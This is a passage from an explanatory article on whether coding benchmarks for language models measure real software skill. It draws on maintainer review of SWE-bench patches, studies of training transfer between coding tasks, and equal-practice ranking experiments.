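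The same score is much weaker evidence that a model "can repair software", because that claim covers languages, projects and standards of quality that the benchmark does not include. Cronbach and Meehl make the same distinction with a counsellor who must predict how someone will behave in a situation for which nobody has measured the test's accuracy, and so has to rely on a theory of what the test measures.

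People often don't know which tasks a benchmark leaves out. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds tasks matching a described use in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. Changing "programming in Python" to "programming in Go" sharply reduced the number of matches. For the use "writing programming functions", most of the matching tasks were in Python, and the ranking of the models compared shifted from one subset of the tasks to another. A company that works in Go and relies on these tasks to compare models would therefore be assuming that skill in Python carries over. That assumption calls for some caution, since Claude Opus 4.7 did far better in Python than in C# on DevBench.

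### Would maintainers accept the code?

An open-source project's maintainers decide whether to merge proposed changes, or patches, into its official code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI models as they would real proposals. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. For the main comparison, they reviewed patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR treated every patch that had failed those tests as rejected.

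The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, even though all 47 had already been merged into their projects. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, while the maintainers would have merged its patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 68% is uncertain by about 7 points because it comes from only 47 fixes, and METR left this uncertainty out of its error estimates. Changing the 68% by 7 points in either direction makes the adjusted gap about 20 or 27 points, so acceptance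 is still well below the test score.

The maintainers rejected some patches only for their style or for not following the project's conventions. Other patches broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests.

A gap that was the same for every model wouldn't affect their ranking. But METR found that GPT-5's patches had considerably more problems with code quality than those from Anthropic's models. It also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that the model completes half the time, once with the tests as the standard and once with the maintainers' decisions:

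| Model | Test-passing patches | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |

GPT-5 has two fewer patches that pass the tests than Sonnet 4.5, but its time horizon by the maintainers' standard is a quarter as long as Sonnet 4.5's. The two sets of time horizons have a rho of 0.46, or 0.80 without GPT-5. Five models are too few to show that the order changes. The time horizons are also rough, because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, and METR considers only the overall drop reliable. Both sets are based on the same tasks and patches, so any change in order that isn't noise comes from how the patches were graded.

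OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular change may also reject other correct solutions. If maintainers would have accepted some of the patches that failed, the gap is smaller than it looks. In a small check, METR found this on one of 27 tasks, and correcting for that rate made little difference. But METR didn't choose those tasks at random, and OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 16% of the whole benchmark, so the true rate may be higher.

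The comparison is unfavorable to the models in one respect, because each model had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the patch. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for the models of late 2026.

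The maintainers' decisions aren't a perfect standard either, since they rejected about a third of the human fixes. Cronbach and Meehl note that a test can become more trustworthy than the judgement that first supported it. Early intelligence tests gained acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions, but psychologists later tended to trust the score when the two disagreed. A coding benchmark could earn that kind of trust if, for example, its scores were better than reviewers' judgements at predicting which patches would later cause trouble.

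### Developers at work

Developers want more from a coding tool than patches that maintainers accept. In a study of AI tools from early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The result surprised METR's researchers. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The researchers now say the slowdown is slightly less surprising given the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, since a developer may have to spend time correcting a patch that passes its tests.

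The slowdown shows that a respectable benchmark score didn't guarantee that a model would help those developers. It doesn't show that benchmark rankings are wrong, because the study compared working with AI to working without it, not stronger models with weaker ones. The study also predates models that score about 95% on the same benchmark.

Copilot Arena comes closer to testing the rankings because its programmers chose between models while they worked. Their choices had almost no correlation with benchmark rankings, but ten models were too few to rule out a moderate correlation. A firmer answer would require a trial that randomly assigned developers to models with a wide range of benchmark scores and measured how much acceptable work the developers finished.

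### How often benchmark creators check

Few benchmark creators compare their benchmarks with real use. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Code generation was the subject of 5.7% of the papers, and the results combine all subjects.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts that researchers disagree about. About a third (35.2%) compared the results with those of similar benchmarks, as convergent validation requires. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

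Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity. The standard was fairly low, because an argument that the tasks came from real coding work could count. The review also reports that 31.2% of papers compared results with a more realistic setting, but its detailed counts show that this figure includes 119 benchmarks that reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Only 23 had made such a comparison, as METR did for SWE-bench Verified.

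Some of these classifications involved judgement. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But 23 is so small that moderate disagreement among reviewers would hardly change the conclusion. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, which include some of the best-known coding benchmarks. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators explain how their tasks relate to real applications, compare their results with existing benchmarks, and check whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

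## What happens when a model is trained for one benchmark

Comparing finished models can show that two benchmarks rank them alike, but changing a model's training and retesting it gives more direct evidence about why. Both scores should rise if the training improves something both benchmarks measure, and only one should rise if the training improves something only that benchmark measures.

If training a model for one benchmark raises its score on that benchmark but not on a second, the training didn't improve whatever the two share. They may still share something. A pupil can raise an exam grade by memorising past papers, even though the exam also depends on knowing the subject.

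### Seven checkpoints and four other tasks

Developers often take a general coding model and train it further on records of an agent fixing reported bugs, in the style of SWE-bench. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven public checkpoints trained this way, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the three models they were trained from. The researchers, mostly from the software company JetBrains, built three new tasks from the code of Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the training had made the models better at software work in general, or even just at Django, they should have scored higher on these new tasks.

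All three tasks use the same 359 methods (functions that belong to a class). In the generation task, the model reads a description of a method and the file it comes from, and writes the missing body. In the completion task, it sees the first half of the method, without the description, and writes the rest. In the repair task, it must find and rewrite one faulty method in the file, using the error messages from failed tests. Django's own tests checked the answers. The models also attempted 341 problems from LiveCodeBench. They had one attempt at each task and no scaffold.

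The table shows how many points each checkpoint gained or lost compared with its starting model. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from the checkpoints' developers.

| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
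| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

Every checkpoint gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but scores fell in 18 of the 28 other comparisons. OpenHands LM 32B rose from 7.0% to 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 13.9% on repairing Django methods.

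The count of 18 is weak evidence of harm, because 28 coin tosses would come out at least that uneven about one time in five. Most of the changes are also small. Only seven of the 28 exceed two standard errors, under the cautious assumption that the two scores in each comparison are independent. All seven are losses, and six come from SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, the two checkpoints that sometimes failed to follow the instructions.

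The other five checkpoints gained 25.6 points on average on SWE-bench Verified. Their average change was +2.6 points on generation, −3.7 on completion, −3.6 on repair and −0.2 on LiveCodeBench. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the training failed to help with the other tasks than that it made the models worse at them.

### Answer formats and scaffolds

SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in the tags that an agent uses to issue commands, which the grading program couldn't read. For this reason, it failed 113 problems on the generation task that its starting model had solved. The 32-billion-parameter version used the requested format and did slightly better than its starting model. Across all seven checkpoints and the three Django tasks, 47.2% of the new failures came from formatting or parsing errors. The rest came from errors in the code itself, such as wrong results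 or invalid syntax.

A model that can't follow a simple format is less useful, but it hasn't necessarily become worse at programming. A further test supports that distinction. Shibaev and colleagues ran the generation task inside the SWE-agent scaffold, where the model had to open the file itself and finish within ten steps:

| Model | No scaffold | Scaffold, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7B starting model | 52.9 | 0.0 |
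| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9 | 24.5 |
| 32B starting model | 64.1 | 8.6 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 |

Inside the scaffold, both checkpoints beat their starting models by a wide margin on a task they hadn't been trained for. But results with the scaffold were no better than direct answers. Even with 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 63.5%, about the same as its starting model without a scaffold. The researchers take this as further evidence against transfer.

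But the table also shows that the 32B starting model could already write 64% of the missing methods when given the file, so its 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified probably reflects difficulty working as an agent more than limited knowledge of Python or Django. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) found that the 7B starting model submitted no change on 45.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, which fell to 6.4% after training on the paper's own mixture of agent tasks. A model can gain many points on SWE-bench just by learning to find a file, edit it and submit the result, and none of that helps when the task is to write one method in a file it has been given.

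### Training on one Django task at a time

The public checkpoints differ in their training data and methods, so Shibaev and colleagues also trained three copies each of a 7-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy on generation, one on completion and one on repair, using 3,180 Django methods that don't appear in the test. Each of the six copies improved on the task it was trained on, by 5.3 to 23.1 points. Scores fell in 13 of the 18 comparisons on the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench.

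The 7B model trained on completion gained 13.1 points on that task but lost 33.2 on generation, although both tasks involve writing the body of a Django method. The researchers attribute the loss to overfitting to the output format. The 32B model trained on completion also lost 22.8 points on repair. Training on repair was less disruptive, raising generation by 5.0 points in the 32B model and 2.8 in the 7B model and lowering no other score by more than 3.4.

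These experiments resemble what a small team might do to adapt an open model. The researchers chose ordinary settings and did not try to get the best possible result. Companies that build leading models train them on many kinds of task at once, partly to avoid losses like these, so the results are weak evidence about whether coding skills are separate in those models. They do show that a model can improve on one coding benchmark without improving on a closely related one.

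### Models far apart in strength

Shibaev and colleagues accept that when two models are far apart, such as a leading commercial system and a small open one, a large and consistent gap on one benchmark is often a reasonable sign of a difference in general capability. They object to using a single benchmark to choose between models with similar scores, or between checkpoints trained for a particular task.

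Their own data fit this concession. They ran eight commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the three Django tasks to check that the tasks were solvable. The rank correlations among those eight are low, but they rise sharply with the addition of the three open starting models, which are mostly much weaker:

| Pair of Django tasks | Eight commercial models | With three open models added |
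|---|---|---|
| Generation and completion | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Generation and repair | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Completion and repair | 0.17 | 0.61 |

With eight models, none of the correlations in the first column is statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro has a large effect on them, because it came second on generation and first on completion but last on repair.

### What carries over between agent tasks

If agent training mainly teaches a model to work inside a scaffold, it should help with other tasks done in the same way. Zhu and colleagues tested this with two further benchmarks. In SWT-Bench, an agent writes a test that exposes a reported bug, and in Commit-0, it builds a software library from a skeleton. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison. All the results below use the same 32B starting model. R2E-Gym and SWE-smith are the datasets used to train two of the checkpoints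 in the JetBrains study.

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Lite | Commit-0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.0 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith | 40.2 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4 | 17.0 | 13.5 |

The first three training sets consist of bug-fixing tasks. All three made the model slightly better at building libraries. SWE-smith also made it better at writing tests, but the other two made it worse. Training for one benchmark can therefore help or harm performance on another, even when the training data look alike.

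Hybrid-Gym trains an agent on four tasks, none of which involves fixing bugs. The agent finds a function from a description, finds the code responsible for a reported problem, marks everything that a function calls, or writes the missing body of a function. After this training, the model solved 32.4% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 7.0%. Xie and colleagues chose these tasks because, on each of the three benchmarks, agents spend around 70% of their actions on reasoning, exploring the project and writing code.

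They then varied the training to see what made it transfer, using 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks. Most of the benefit disappeared when the agent described its plan in a message instead of writing it into the project as a comment. Training on LiveCodeBench problems placed inside a dummy project didn't transfer well either, apparently because those problems give the agent nothing to search. Practising on the same 12 projects that SWE-bench uses gave no extra benefit. With only 50 tasks, they could easily have missed small effects, but the last result makes the JetBrains findings less surprising. If bug-fixing practice teaches agents how to work and not what Django contains, there is little reason to expect gains on Django tasks that need no agent.

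This fits Thomson's account of overlapping small skills. A fair test of that account requires identifying the shared skills before measuring the transfer, and Xie and colleagues did this for some of them.

### Reinforcement learning in small and large models

Most of the training described so far teaches a model to imitate successful examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained this way, is the only one of the seven public checkpoints that improved on most of the other tasks, though by at most 4.5 points.

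Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in stages and tested them after each one. The stages on contest problems and software repair each improved scores on that kind of coding and left scores on the other almost unchanged. In the contest stage, LiveCodeBench v6 scores rose by 2.4 to 4.1 points, while SWE-bench Verified scores changed by between −0.1 and +1.0. The preceding stage, on mathematics, had raised SWE-bench Verified scores by at least as much, with gains of 0.1 to 2.3 points. The later stage on software repair raised SWE-bench Verified scores from 31.6% to 37.2% in the 8B model that can answer with or without extended reasoning, and from 39.6% to 43.1% in the 14B model, while their LiveCodeBench scores fell by 0.4 and 0.2 points, respectively.

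The best evidence from a much larger model suggests more transfer, at least among agent tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 tasks in software projects and 700 at the command line. The reward was the share of the requested checks that the model's work passed, or zero if it broke anything that had functioned before.

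Partial credit matters because the method trains the model by comparing eight attempts at the same task. If each attempt has a 5% chance of full success, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time, and an all-or-nothing reward would then give the model nothing to learn from.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
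| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Scores rose on all six benchmarks, including four that came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, which involves building complete systems that can take many hours, the model used scaffolds it hadn't seen in training. So its gains were not confined to one scaffold, although some of the smaller checkpoints' gains may have been.

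Each result comes from a single run, and the gain on SWE-Marathon is only from one task to five. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro isn't significant by itself either, but the combined result is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has an interest in showing that they work.

Before the training, Kimi often failed DeepSWE tasks narrowly. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. On one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. After training, it put them in the place given in the description and passed every test. The researchers conclude that the model learned to finish work properly by checking each requirement and preserving what already worked. They mostly read attempts at tasks that the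 trained model had newly solved, so the examples suggest how it improved but don't show how often each habit mattered.

Those habits may not be specific to programming. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 long tasks that required several tools but involved no software engineering. The model gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 2, though the second gain is only two or three tasks. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that the trained model had become better at choosing goals, keeping track of its work and checking that it had finished, in both office tasks and software projects. If that is right, agentic coding benchmarks partly measure a shared ability to carry out long tasks, which would also help explain why coding scores don't separate cleanly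 from scores in other subjects.

None of this directly contradicts the JetBrains study. All six benchmarks in the Kimi experiment require an agent to run commands and check the results. The experiment did not include contest problems or tests without a scaffold, where the smaller checkpoints failed to improve.

### Giving every model the same practice

If training for one benchmark raises a model's score on that benchmark but not on others, rankings will differ between benchmarks whenever developers have prepared their models differently. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this kind of training from contamination. A developer who includes many examples of a task in the training data hasn't leaked the test or broken any rule, but the model will score higher than an equally capable one trained on fewer examples.

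Differences in preparation could substantially lower the correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose the shared part of models' scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, luck has a standard deviation of 3 points on each benchmark, and the effect of preparation has a standard deviation of 10 points and is unrelated across benchmarks. The earlier formula then gives a correlation of 100/(100 + 9 + 100), or 0.48. If every model had the same preparation, the correlation would be 100/109, or 0.92.

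In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) studied 61 open models with at most 14 billion parameters. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained a copy of every model on the same practice examples and then ranked the copies. Before this training, two benchmarks agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs on average (Kendall's tau of 0.52). After it, they agreed on 88% (tau of 0.76), and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

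After the training, the first principal component explained 86% of the variance, up from 70%. Among Qwen models alone, it explained 93%. The benchmarks' subject also mattered little. Question-answering benchmarks had an average tau of 0.83 with one another and 0.81 with medical knowledge benchmarks.

None of the 24 benchmarks tests coding. They cover language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine, and most are multiple choice. A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), gets a similar improvement in agreement without practice examples, but its comparison of GSM8K and MathQA covers mathematics, not coding. It is therefore unknown whether equal practice would bring coding rankings together to the same degree. Agentic coding tasks involve many more steps than a multiple-choice question, so a short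 round of practice might not be enough to equalise the models.

### What unequal practice does to a ranking

The JetBrains study found that training didn't carry over, while the train-before-test study found that a single factor dominates after training. These results could both hold, because Zhang and colleagues tested each copy of a model only on the benchmark it had been trained for and so didn't measure transfer. Skills may be separate and each need their own training, while some models learn every skill better than other models do. That would be a version of the "contingent" world in which scores rise together because of models' capacity to learn as well as developers' effort.

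The two studies imply that two coding benchmarks may rank models differently only because some models were trained more for one of the tests, rather than because the models differ in ability. Such training could also explain why the cluster of open models did well on HumanEval+ and much worse on LiveCodeBench.

The JetBrains scores allow a rough check of this within coding. The ten models include seven that had trained on SWE-bench-style work and three starting models that hadn't. Leaving out the three unprepared models raises the rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and three of the four other tasks:

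| Compared with SWE-bench Verified | All ten models | Seven trained checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Completion | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Repair | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.43 | 0.68 |

With only seven models, none of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant, and including the very weak SWE-agent-LM-7B raises all of them. The seven models were also trained for only one of the two benchmarks in each pair, and their training differed. Still, the correlations change in the direction expected from unequal training.

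If model rankings agreed more across benchmarks after equal practice, that wouldn't show that the benchmarks measure one ability, because a common cause, such as training compute, could also produce the agreement. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models with more training compute tended to score higher on the first component.

It is also difficult to give equal practice to the models that people most want to compare, because many benchmarks supply no training examples and some companies don't let outsiders train their models. Developers also have a reason to prepare for popular tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* presents a proof that current benchmarks put developers in a contest with no Nash equilibrium, which means that at least one developer could always gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, giving every model the same training before the test produces exactly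 one equilibrium, which ranks models by their underlying quality.

Which ranking is more useful depends on how the model will be used. A company that will train a model on its own code needs to know how good the model can become. If the company will use the model as released, it needs the ordinary score, because a model that submits an empty patch is no help, even if training could improve it.
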